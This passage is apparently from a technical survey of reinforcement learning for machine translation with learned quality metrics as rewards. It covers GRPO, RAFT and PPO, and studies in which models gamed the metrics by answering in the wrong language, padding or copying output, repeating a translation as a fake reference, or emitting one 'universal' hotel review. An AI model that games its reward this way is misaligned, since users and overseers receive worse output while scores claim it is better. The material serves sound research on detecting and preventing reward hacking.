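E is an average over source texts and sampled groups. The sums run over the outputs i and the tokens t of each output, and |y_i| is the number of tokens in output i. Token t of output i is y_i,t, and the tokens before it are y_i,<t. π is the policy being updated, and π_old is a frozen copy of the policy that produced the samples, so the ratio ρ measures how much more probable a token has become since sampling.

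The clip function keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time and its output has a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases J, but raising it further adds nothing, because J then uses the clipped term, which is smaller. If the output has a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops increasing J once it has fallen by 20 per cent. Clipping discourages large changes based on a single batch, but it doesn't limit the total change over a run, because each new batch starts from a new π_old. Twenty successive increases of 20 per cent would multiply a token's probability by 38. Clipping also matters only when several updates use the same samples. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so ρ was still exactly 1 at each update.

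The last term is the KL penalty, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the same kind of frozen reference model that DPO uses:

D_i,t = q − log q − 1, where q = π_ref(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t) / π(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t).

D is 0 when the two models give the token the same probability, and about 0.19 when the policy has doubled it. The weight β sets how heavily training penalizes D. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and 64 samples per problem. Translation papers tend to use smaller groups and a weaker penalty. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used eight samples and a β of 0.01. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also used eight samples but set β to 0, which removes the penalty.

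### Four candidates, one in the wrong language

Suppose the policy produces four candidates for one source sentence. Three are correct translations, and the fourth is fluent but in the wrong language. The metric can't detect the wrong language and gives the fourth candidate the highest score. The table uses invented scores to show the advantages with and without a language-identification gate that sets the reward of any wrong-language output to 0.

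| Candidate | Reward | Advantage | Reward with gate | Advantage with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.82 | −0.11 | 0.82 | +0.63 |
| B, correct | 0.80 | −0.55 | 0.80 | +0.58 |
| C, correct | 0.78 | −0.99 | 0.78 | +0.52 |
| D, wrong language | 0.90 | +1.65 | 0 | −1.73 |

Without the gate, the mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is about 0.046. D is 0.075 above the mean, or about 1.65 standard deviations. Its score raises the mean above the scores of all three correct translations, so the update makes even the best of them less probable.

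With the gate, the mean falls to 0.60, and training now suppresses D and favours the other three. However, the standard deviation rises to about 0.35, and dividing by this much larger number almost erases the differences between the correct translations. The gap between A and C shrinks from 0.88 to 0.12. From this group, the model learns to write in the right language but learns very little about which correct translation is best.

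A harsher penalty would make this worse. In a group of G outputs, if one scores far below the rest and the rest are nearly equal, its advantage approaches −√(G−1). For a group of four, that limit is −1.73, which D has already reached. A reward of −10 would therefore suppress D no more than a reward of 0, but it would shrink the gap between A's and C's advantages to less than 0.01. If D instead received 0.76, just below C's reward, the four advantages would be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This would suppress D a little less and still separate A from C.

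In practice, gates tend to be harsh. Liu and colleagues give wrong-language outputs −25, the bottom of the negated MetricX scale, while a correct translation can earn up to +20 because their reward includes a bonus for covering the source's words. This gap flattens the differences between the other outputs, but only in groups that contain a wrong-language output, so the problem fades as such outputs become rare. RAFT avoids the problem because it selects A however low D scores, so He and colleagues could set the penalty to minus infinity.

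GRPO's comparison within the group also causes a problem when all the outputs are equally bad. If all four candidates were in the wrong language, the gate would give each of them 0, and the formula would divide zero by zero. *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026), on speech translation, sets the advantages to 0 in such groups, so the model learns nothing from them. These groups are most likely in languages that the model can barely write. Liu and colleagues trained only on language directions where the starting model scored between 1 and 20 spBLEU, to avoid directions that were too hard or too easy.

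Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. Rewards of 0.820, 0.819, 0.818 and 0.817 produce the same advantages as 0.82, 0.72, 0.62 and 0.52, although the differences in the first set are probably noise. Direct Quality Optimization discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.005, but standard GRPO has no such threshold. *GRRM* (2026) therefore argues that a reward model for GRPO must rank the outputs within a group accurately. This is hard because learned metrics are much worse at ranking single translations than at ranking whole systems.

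### How a rare fault spreads

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's outputs have a fault that the metric always scores above a proper translation. RAFT then selects a faulty output whenever at least one of the k candidates has the fault. If p is the current share of faulty outputs, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With eight candidates, 7.7 per cent of the first round's training examples would be faulty. If the model reproduced each round's share exactly, the figure would be 47 per cent in the second round and over 99 per cent in the third. Growth is slower in practice, because the model moves only part of the way towards that share in each round and the metric doesn't overrate a fault every time. But it still compounds, and a fault can look harmless for much of a run. He and colleagues saw outputs in the wrong language or of the wrong length stay rare through the early and middle rounds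 and then surge.

The same thing can happen under GRPO, which reinforces an overrated fault most strongly while it is rare. In a group of eight, a single overrated output can have an advantage of up to 2.65. If half the group has the fault, the advantage is about 1, and if every output has it and earns the same reward, the advantage is 0. The reinforcement then stops, but there are no better samples left to reinforce instead.

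With a fixed set of pairs, the metric scores the translations only once, so if 7.7 per cent of the chosen translations are faulty at the start of training, 7.7 per cent are still faulty at the end. Online sampling effectively searches for translations that the metric overrates. A run like that of He and colleagues samples 82,000 translations, so a fault with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about eight times even if training never made it more common.

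A reward model can also lose accuracy as the policy changes, as Li, Yu and colleagues found with colloquial video subtitles in *RIVAL* (2025). They trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of a weaker LLM, which it did with 99.5 per cent accuracy. When they then trained the weaker LLM against it with GRPO, the reward kept rising, but the LLM began to add content that was not in the source. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between the two models' translations narrowed at first and then widened. Li and colleagues think the reward model could not judge the new translations reliably because its training data included only the weaker LLM's original ones.

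### Is online training worth the risk?

*DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct solutions from the original model with fine-tuning on correct solutions from the current one. The two worked about equally well early in training, but using the current model's solutions worked clearly better later, when that model had moved further from the original. The answers to those problems could be checked, though, so the comparison is little evidence of what happens when the reward is faulty.

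Liu and colleagues compared two ways of using the same reward to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual LLM, for translation. In one, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from the original model and fine-tuned it once on the best, which amounts to a single round of RAFT. In the other, they ran GRPO. The table gives averages over 1,414 language directions. Outputs in the wrong language received the lowest possible xCOMET score.

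| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.27 | 64.97 |
| One round of best-of-32 fine-tuning | 18.82 | 67.27 |
| GRPO | 19.49 | 71.34 |

GRPO did better on both metrics, but the single round produced about 70 per cent of GRPO's gain in spBLEU and only 36 per cent of its gain in xCOMET. The extra benefit of GRPO was therefore larger on xCOMET, a learned metric that may share errors with the MetricX reward. GRPO also both learns from low-scoring samples and draws fresh ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

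### PPO and REINFORCE

GRPO is a simplified version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also uses the clipped ratio. PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a value model, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it doesn't need a value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. Dong and colleagues point out that PPO typically keeps four models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), whereas RAFT can load one at a time.

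REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, maximises the reward times the log-probability of the output, without clipping. Its updates vary a lot from sample to sample, so later versions subtract a baseline from the reward. *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes the leave-one-out version, in which the baseline is the average reward of the other samples for the same input. This version does not divide by the standard deviation, so the difference between A and C in the four-candidate example would be about 0.05 with or without the gate. *R1-T1* (2025) and *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025) train translators with another variant, REINFORCE++.

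*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compares plain REINFORCE with PPO for English-to-French translation, using one xCOMET score per output as the reward. After SFT, the model scored 91.1 on xCOMET. REINFORCE raised this to 91.3 and PPO to 91.7. Their COMET scores were within 0.1 of each other. These results suggest that the choice of algorithm matters less than the choice of reward.

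### Rewards for single tokens

*PAMT* (2026) shows in its derivation that standard GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. If a long translation has one mistranslated word and a below-average score, training makes all its words less probable, including the good ones. The good words should regain probability over many samples because they also appear in better translations, but learning this way is slow.

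Ramos and colleagues tried to speed up learning with xCOMET's error labels. They gave each token its own reward instead of giving one reward to the whole output. A token received 8 if xCOMET found no error in it, 4 if it was part of a minor error, 2 for a major error and 1 for a critical one. They adapted PPO to compute the ratio and advantage separately for each token. The table shows the results for Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation LLM, on English-to-German test data from WMT 2024.

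| Training | BLEU | COMET | xCOMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.14 | 72.18 | 88.90 | 69.18 |
| CPO on fixed pairs | 43.15 | 70.65 | 87.80 | 68.23 |
| PPO, one xCOMET reward per output | 45.59 | 72.73 | 90.50 | 70.58 |
| PPO, xCOMET rewards per token | 46.92 | 74.66 | 91.90 | 71.80 |

Token-level rewards did best on all four metrics. The increase in BLEU makes it less likely that the model only learned to raise its xCOMET score without translating better. CPO's poor result is weaker evidence against offline training than it looks, because its pairs compare the model's outputs with human references, and mixing the two can hurt CPO's performance.

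The human ratings are less clear. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations from an older translation network, NLLB, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average scores were 62.2 for sentence-level PPO, 61.5 for token-level PPO, 59.4 for SFT, 56.4 for CPO and 68.0 for the human references. Both kinds of PPO beat SFT, but token-level rewards did not improve on sentence-level ones, although COMET, xCOMET and BLEURT had all favoured them on this test set. In a separate evaluation of Tower, which included many longer texts, token-level training averaged 82.6, 2.3 points more than sentence-level training. The advantage was clearest for long sentences, where a single score gives the least information about which words are wrong.

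The gains also depended on the numbers assigned to each error severity. In English-to-French tests with NLLB, the 8-4-2-1 scale raised COMET from 86.0 after SFT to 87.2. Penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 25, modelled on MQM, left it at 86.0. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt jumps between penalties, which can destabilise training. In the same tests, the best scale raised BLEU by a point but lowered chrF from 67.6 to 60.1. These two lexical metrics normally move together, and Ramos and colleagues don't fully explain why they diverged.

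Token-level rewards also have trouble with omissions, because missing words have no tokens to penalise. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes adding advantages based on marked errors to advantages based on scores for the whole output, in models of up to 27 billion parameters. An omission can then count against the translation, provided that the metric scoring the whole output detects it.

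## What went wrong with the first quality-estimation rewards?

If a metric scores translations with a particular fault too highly, online training makes that fault more common. In 2024, He et al. identified two such faults, both obvious to any reader, in what they describe as the first successful use of a QE metric as a reward for training translation models.

### Twelve training runs

The experiment used Llama-2-7B, an LLM trained mainly on English text, and NLLB-200-1.3B, an older type of network built to translate between 200 languages. Each model was trained separately on a high-resource set of languages (English to and from Chinese and German) and a low-resource set (Ukrainian to and from English and Czech). Each training run covered all four directions in a set, with the same number of sentences for each.

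The reward came from one of three QE metrics. COMET-QE-DA was trained on direct assessments, and COMET-QE-MQM is the same metric trained further on MQM ratings. UniTE-MUP can score a translation with or without a reference, and He and colleagues used it without one. With two models and two sets of languages, the three rewards gave twelve combinations.

In every run, the researchers first trained the model on example translations and then with RAFT, using eight candidates per sentence. RAFT ran for ten rounds with Llama-2 and twenty with NLLB. The researchers tracked quality with COMET and BLEURT but relied mainly on BLEURT, because COMET turned out to share some of the reward's faults.

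With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, three of the four runs showed overoptimisation. In two of them, BLEURT rose and then fell, so stopping early could still have produced a good model. In the third, BLEURT fell from the start. The other two rewards also led to overoptimisation in most settings.

Judging by the final scores, Llama-2 avoided overoptimisation on the low-resource languages. Plain RAFT raised its BLEURT score from 58.6 to 69.6 and its score on the lexical metric chrF from 38.2 to 48.5, so the gain was probably real. Yet the same reward on the same languages ruined NLLB. A metric's faults do no harm until the policy samples outputs that trigger them, and the two models evidently sampled different outputs. He and colleagues suspect that the language pair, the reward and the starting model all matter, but they did not test these separately.

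### Three versions of one heading

One of their examples is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, which the model had to translate into English. These are the scores from COMET-QE-DA:

| Candidate | Fault | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | none | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five rules such as "Never drink alone" | invented content | 5.60 |
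| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German instead of English | 4.58 |

The correct translation has the lowest score of the three. If these were the candidates, RAFT would train the model on the padded version, or on the German if the padded version were not among them.

The padding occurs because the heading ends with a colon, and an LLM that has learned to continue text readily supplies the list that seems to be missing. The added rules are fluent and sensible but have no basis in the source.

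He et al. sorted the most common faulty outputs into two groups. Some were much too long or too short, including those that contained repeated text. Others were in the wrong language, including those that copied the source.

### COMET goes up, the translations collapse

NLLB did worst on the low-resource languages. The table shows its scores before and after plain RAFT with COMET-QE-DA as the reward.

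| Direction | COMET before | COMET after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | chrF before | chrF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 45.3 | 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 36.6 | 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 20.7 |

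Average COMET rose by 2.4 points, but BLEURT fell by 18 points. chrF fell to about 10 in three of the four directions, which means that the outputs had very little text in common with the references. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that many were in the wrong language. The exception was English to Ukrainian, which improved on all three metrics.

COMET's change also varied by translation direction, which the average obscures. COMET fell for translation from Ukrainian, though by much less than BLEURT. For Czech to Ukrainian, it rose by 16.5 points while BLEURT fell by 13.3.

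The other rewards did not prevent the collapse. With UniTE-MUP, average BLEURT fell slightly further, to 39.4, while COMET rose to 73.5. With COMET-QE-MQM, BLEURT fell to 51.9 and COMET rose to 73.9.

He et al. also saw overoptimisation with minimum risk training, an older method that samples several candidate translations and shifts probability towards those with better scores, so the problem is not unique to RAFT.

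### RAFT+ and its two tests

Their remedy, RAFT+, subtracts a penalty P from the reward of any candidate that fails one of two tests:

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P if y has an unacceptable length or is in the wrong language, and r(x, y) otherwise.

With P set to infinity, RAFT never selects such a candidate as long as another one passes.

The length test divides the number of output tokens by the number of source tokens. The ratio must lie in an interval [L, U], which the researchers set separately for each language pair from the supervised fine-tuning examples. If the interval were 0.9 to 1.3, a 20-token source would need a translation of 18 to 26 tokens. The other test uses an off-the-shelf language detector to check that the output is in the requested language. In the whisky example, the list of rules would fail the length test and the German would fail the language test, leaving the correct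 translation as the winner.

The length test accepts only the most common 50 per cent of length ratios, so about half of the example translations would apparently fail it. RAFT can use such a strict test because it needs only one acceptable candidate out of eight. But the narrow range might also teach the model to avoid translations that are rightly short or long, and He and colleagues did not test for that.

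The table gives average BLEURT scores for all twelve combinations. Each pair of numbers is plain RAFT followed by RAFT+.

| Languages and model | Before | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource, Llama-2 | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| High-resource, NLLB | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| Low-resource, Llama-2 | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
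| Low-resource, NLLB | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

RAFT+ beat plain RAFT in ten of the twelve settings and beat the starting model in eleven. The two tests helped most with low-resource NLLB, where plain RAFT collapsed and RAFT+ gained over six points. Elsewhere the difference was often below one point. These figures make plain RAFT look better than it was, because they come from the checkpoint that did best on a development set and so may not reflect a decline later in training.

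During training with COMET-QE-DA, the reward under RAFT+ grew more slowly than under plain RAFT, and in one run it fell, but BLEURT rose in all four settings. Part of plain RAFT's extra reward therefore came from faulty outputs.

Some of the larger gains probably came from repairing a weak starting model. After fine-tuning, high-resource NLLB scored only 48.4 on BLEURT and 15.2 on chrF for Chinese to English, which suggests many of its outputs weren't usable English. RAFT+ with COMET-QE-MQM raised these scores to 62.9 and 43.2. For translation out of English, where the model had started well, BLEURT fell slightly. He et al. think that training concentrated on the directions where it could raise the reward quickly.

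RAFT+ did use data efficiently. In the low-resource setting, Llama-2 improved more from RAFT+ on about 10,000 untranslated sentences than from fine-tuning on up to 3 million more sentence pairs. The researchers partly blame the poor quality of those pairs, which came from automatically matching Wikipedia sentences. Larger versions of NLLB gained more from RAFT+, while a network without pretraining gained nothing, even after supervised training on 80 million sentence pairs. Like Direct Quality Optimization, RAFT+ seems mostly to draw on what the model had already learned.

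### Did people agree?

Professional translators compared Llama-2's translations of the English–Chinese test sets before and after RAFT+. They saw the source and both translations, and chose the better one or called it a tie. They judged the RAFT+ translation better or equal in 92.5 per cent of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3 per cent for Chinese to English.

These percentages include ties, so they overstate how often RAFT+ improved a translation. Ties probably account for much of the English-to-Chinese figure, which was the higher of the two even though BLEURT had hardly changed. For Chinese to English, the percentage was lower but BLEURT had risen by more than three points. The study does show that RAFT+ seldom made a translation worse, since the original model's version was better in only 7.5 per cent of cases for English to Chinese and 12.7 per cent for Chinese to English.

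The study did not include plain RAFT, so the evidence that the two tests help comes only from automatic metrics. No one rated the low-resource translations, where the worst failures had occurred.

He and colleagues acknowledge that an invented sentence passes both of RAFT+'s tests if it is of normal length and in the right language. They suspect that errors of this kind explain why high-resource NLLB got worse with UniTE-MUP as the reward. They also warn that language detectors are unreliable for very rare languages, so RAFT+ may fail where wrong-language output is most likely.

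### Why German can outscore English

Like COMETKiwi, COMET-QE has no input that specifies the requested language, so it gives "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" the same score whether the request was for German or English. At best, it can learn from its training data which source and target languages are usually paired.

The multilingual encoder adds to the problem because it places similar meanings close together. Switching languages may therefore change the vectors very little, so small differences in wording can decide which output scores higher. In the whisky example, the German is arguably more natural than "The rule of drinking".

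In the extreme case where the model copies the source, COMET's |h−s| term, which compares the output with the source, is exactly zero, as if the copy preserved the meaning perfectly.

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, tested metrics on these faults directly. Their collection has 36,476 examples, each with a good translation and an incorrect one, and they counted how often a metric gave the good one a higher score. In one part of the collection, the incorrect translation was in a language similar to the requested one, such as Catalan for Spanish. Their results, converted to percentages, are as follows:

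| Metric | Uses a reference | Good translation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 85% |
| COMET (2022) | yes | 34% |
| COMETKiwi | no | 32% |
| COMET-QE | no | 25% |

The test is deliberately hard. The good translation came from a machine and the wrong-language one from a human, so the human translation may well have conveyed the meaning better. Still, a reward for translation into Spanish should give Catalan a low score, no matter how good it is.

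Some of the reference-free metrics almost always scored an untranslated copy of the whole source sentence above the real translation. COMETKiwi was an exception. Amrhein and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to represent languages differently, but it clearly hadn't learned enough to handle similar languages.

### A reference only helps so much

A reference translation is in the requested language, so it should expose an output that isn't. How well this works depends on which language the output is in. Zouhar and colleagues took one system's translations of the same English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese and had COMET score each of them against the references in all three languages:

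| Output | Russian reference | Ukrainian reference | Chinese reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

Translating into Russian when the task was Ukrainian lowered the score by only 2.5 points. A model that writes fluent Russian and poor Ukrainian could easily make up that difference by answering in Russian. Even a Chinese translation scored higher against a Russian reference than an unrelated Russian sentence did, so matching the meaning affected the score more than matching the language.

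NLLB's collapsed outputs scored between 64.7 and 73.8 on COMET, well within the range of the wrong-language scores in this table. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of any wrong-language output to 0 and checking BLEU or chrF, which drop sharply when the language changes.

Newer metrics have the same weakness. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo et al., 2026) used metrics to choose among machine translations of 3,277 documents for that year's WMT competition. Seven models supplied up to 26 candidates per document, and the researchers kept the one that ranked best on MetricX-24 and a larger version of COMETKiwi. A language detector then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, 145 of them correctly. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. For one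 film dialogue transcript, a Russian version scored better than a correct Kazakh one on MetricX-24, COMETKiwi and xCOMET, so no weighting of the three would have favored the Kazakh version.

The researchers also tried using the three best candidates for each document as references for one another, scoring each with COMET against the other two and keeping the winner. This left 87 documents flagged, because candidates in the same wrong language score well against each other. A penalty based on the language detector brought the number to zero and barely worsened the MetricX score. But the detector had also mistaken nine correct Indonesian translations for Malay, so the penalty affected good translations too. Kanojia and colleagues conclude that a language test is only as good as its detector, much as He and colleagues had warned.

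### Faults that the raters seldom saw

The invented whisky rules probably scored so well because the metric's training data contains too few severe errors for it to learn how heavily to penalize them. The missing target language can't explain the high score, since the rules were in English.

In *ACES*, Amrhein and colleagues created additions by deleting a phrase from the source while leaving its translation in the output. COMET-QE scored the correct translation above the padded one in only 23 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for COMETKiwi and 87 per cent for BLEU, which directly compares the words with the reference. COMET-QE belongs to the same family as two of the three rewards in the RAFT experiments, so the padded whisky heading was probably not a chance error.

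Empty outputs are a simpler test. A human rater would give an empty line 0. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMETKiwi gave empty lines an average of 0.54 for German to English, against 0.79 for a real system's translations and 0.45 for fluent but unrelated sentences. For 8 of 550 sentences, the empty line scored higher than the real translation. The score of an empty line also varied with the source sentence, although every empty line is equally bad. The metric had apparently learned that some sources tend to receive higher ratings, and it applied this even to empty lines.

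Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with the competition year written in front of each translation to show how readily a metric learns such associations. Ratings had been higher in 2021 than in 2019. On new data, the retrained metric gave an average score of 0.749 when every translation was labelled "2021" and 0.737 when the same translations were labelled "2019". The effect is small, but a policy trained on these scores could raise its reward just by writing "2021".

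Less obvious errors also go undetected. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 100 translations of each sentence, used COMET to score each one against the others, and chose the one with the highest average score. This resembles a single selection step of RAFT, except that the other samples serve as references. In one German sentence, a musician called Green leaves a band in 1970, but the translation COMET scored highest gives the year as 1980.

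Such mistakes were common. When translations were chosen with BLEU, 4.4 per cent of numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2 per cent with a version of COMET trained on direct assessments and 16.6 per cent with one trained on MQM ratings. COMET also led to more errors in people's names.

Amrhein and Sennrich point out that COMET was trained on ratings of beam-search output. Beam search looks for the most probable translation, and such translations contain fewer wrong numbers and names than random samples. RAFT and GRPO need random samples to explore alternatives, so the metric has to score more of the errors that its training covered least.

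Adding the missing errors to the metric's training data only partly fixed the problem. The researchers retrained COMET with artificial examples of wrong numbers and names, then repeated the English-to-German test. They scored how well the numbers in the chosen translations matched the source, with 100 as a perfect match. This score rose from 89.1 to 90.2, compared with 93.5 for human translations. For names, which they compared with a reference translation, the score rose from 54.2 to 60.5, while a second human translation scored 77.7.

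### One hotel review for every sentence

The most extreme failure comes from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained translation networks between English and German, Chinese and Finnish by minimum risk training, with a different metric as the target each time. For every source sentence x with reference y, this method minimises

Σ P(ŷ|x) Δ(ŷ, y),

where the sum runs over 12 candidate translations ŷ, P is the model's probability for each, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric score rises.

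Training the English-to-German network on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15 per cent and reduced its BLEU score to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the network produced the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff and includes a word that doesn't exist. For another 386, it produced the same review with one letter capitalised differently. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The best English-to-German system at WMT in 2022 averaged 0.78 on the same version of BLEURT.

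Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations, because they score well against any reference. Training on BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, led to similar outputs, and the German-to-English network often just repeated "Mallorca!".

The networks may have produced the hotel review because their training data contained many similar reviews, which made such sentences easy to generate. It is less clear why BLEURT scored these sentences so highly. Yan and colleagues suspect biases in BLEURT's artificial training data, but they did not test this by retraining the metric.

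Mixing in the usual supervised loss, which rewards the exact words of the reference translation, prevented the collapse. With roughly equal weights for the two losses, BLEURT and the other learned metrics improved while the word-matching metrics held steady. RAFT+ has no supervised loss of this kind because it trains on source sentences without references.

Training on COMET and UniTE lowered BLEU in these experiments but did not produce universal translations. This doesn't contradict the failures under COMET-QE, because each model appears to have translated in only one direction and so had little opportunity to write in the wrong language.

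Yan and colleagues also noticed that metrics built on the same pretrained encoder tended to rise and fall together during training. COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa, while BLEURT uses BERT. This helps explain the misleading COMET scores for low-resource NLLB. All three rewards were closely related to COMET, and COMET rose with them while BLEURT fell.

The models in the RAFT experiments had not trained against BLEURT, so it was a useful check despite its serious faults. But it would not have exposed a fault that all the metrics share, for instance because they learn from the same WMT ratings.

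## Did newer metrics and GRPO remove the problem?

Newer metrics and GRPO did not remove the problem. The collapses of 2024 happened with early QE metrics and RAFT. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues trained LLMs with GRPO on source sentences that had no translations, using the negated MetricX-24 score, calculated without a reference, as the reward. Their main model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, ended up producing more than 90% of its outputs in the wrong language.

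Liu and colleagues then extended the reward until the collapse stopped, and named the resulting method WALAR. They trained on 254,000 news sentences in 22 languages, spread evenly over 1,016 language directions. They applied WALAR to LLaMAX, the general-purpose LLM Qwen3-8B, and Google's TranslateGemma-4B.

### Serious faults, small penalties

With MetricX-24 alone as the reward, the models learned several ways to score well with bad outputs. They wrote in the wrong language or paraphrased the source in its original language instead of translating it. They also added or omitted content, and one small model wrote its translation twice.

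The paper illustrates four of these faults with Chinese translations of an English sentence saying that USA Gymnastics and the United States Olympic Committee share the goal of making gymnastics safe for athletes. The scores below are reference-free, and those from xCOMET are out of 100.

| Output | MetricX-24, negated | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 | 90.0 |
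| Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.9 |
| English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 | 99.2 |
| Chinese translation with an added clause | −2.05 | 81.1 |

Each of these MetricX scores is equivalent to only two or three minor errors on the MQM scale. The translation with the added clause, about athletes being able to concentrate on training and competition, has the best MetricX score. It also has the worst xCOMET score, while the English paraphrase has a nearly perfect one. Liu and colleagues don't report scores for a correct Chinese translation, so this example doesn't show whether the faulty outputs would have scored better than one.

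Another of their examples shows how much a model can raise its score by not translating. In the English source, the founder of Ring, a doorbell company, started it because the doorbell was inaudible from the workshop in the garage. One Chinese output omits this and invents a business plan to attract customers with doorbells. It scored −3.70, and a Japanese translation scored −3.59. An English paraphrase scored −0.66, about three points better than either. In a French-to-German example, an Italian translation and a French paraphrase both scored better than −0.4.

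MetricX-24, like COMETKiwi, has no input for the requested language, and its artificial training errors don't make up for this because Juraska and colleagues included no translations into the wrong language and no copies of the source. Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET on three types of artificial hallucination: random sentences, unrelated translations that resemble the source in meaning, and short phrases repeated up to ten times. None of these resembles a good Korean translation of a sentence that should have been translated into Chinese.

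### The translation that came with its own copy

In early experiments, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, showed a fault that Liu and colleagues call a self-generated reference. In the gymnastics example, the output is a Chinese translation, a line that reads "Chinese translation:", and the same translation again. After training on MetricX-24 alone, the model did this in 100 per cent of cases.

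Their explanation is based on how the metric receives its input. MetricX-24, which works with or without a reference, reads everything as one continuous text, with a label before each part:

- With a reference, the input contains the source, the candidate translation and the reference, in that order.
- Without a reference, the input contains only the source and the candidate.
- If the candidate repeats itself, the input contains the source, the translation and a copy of the translation.

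The last input looks much like the first because the copy is where the reference would normally be and matches the translation perfectly. In the metric's training data, translations that closely matched the reference were usually rated highly, so the network gives a high score even though the input contains no actual reference.

This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it separately, and two facts complicate it. MetricX-24's artificial training errors included duplicated translations, and in tests without a reference the metric detected plain duplicates about 98 per cent of the time. The line between the two copies may therefore have mattered, since it separates them roughly as a label would. Liu and colleagues also apply the explanation to xCOMET, where it fits less well. xCOMET's input is the translation, then the source, then the reference, so a copy attached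 to the translation comes before the source, not in the reference's place.

The fault did not occur with Qwen3-8B or LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca. A very small model may be more likely to repeat itself in the first place. But these models also differ in their training, so we can't be sure size was the reason.

MetricX-25's new input format should make this trick harder. Juraska and colleagues put the reference before the translation and enclosed each text in its own pair of delimiters, so a copy added to the end of the translation would no longer be where the reference belongs. The input also includes language names, which are mainly meant for texts that should stay untranslated and for translation between dialects, but could also help the metric penalise output in the wrong language. However, Juraska and colleagues evaluated MetricX-25 on human ratings of competition systems and did not train a translator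 against it.

### From 8 per cent wrong to 92 per cent

LLaMAX failed mainly by switching languages. Liu and colleagues measured how often its outputs were in the wrong language and how long they were on average:

| Model or text | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX before training | 7.67% | 83 |
| Trained on MetricX-24 alone | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX-24 and a language gate | 3.96% | 79 |
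| WALAR | 4.44% | 65 |
| Reference translations | 0% | 62 |

Output in the wrong language was already fairly common before training. If 7.67 per cent of samples have this fault, about 47 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one such sample, so GRPO had many opportunities to reinforce it.

Gaming the reward made LLaMAX's outputs shorter. Their average length fell by more than half and ended about a third below that of the references, so a rule against long outputs would have missed most of the gaming. In the RAFT experiments, by contrast, the whisky heading had grown into a list of rules.

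The shorter outputs do not prove that the model left out content. LLMs split text in languages with little training data into more tokens, so the same sentence can take far fewer tokens in English than in Kannada. A model that switches to a major language will therefore write fewer tokens even if it translates everything. Since 92 per cent of outputs were in the wrong language, the switch in language could account for much of the drop.

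Another limitation of the language-gate figures is that Liu and colleagues used the same detector, GlotLID, both as the gate during training and to count wrong-language outputs afterwards. If GlotLID mistakes one language for another, the reward and the evaluation will contain the same error. The gate still almost certainly worked, because a rise to 92 per cent is far too large to be a detector error.

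### What WALAR adds to the reward

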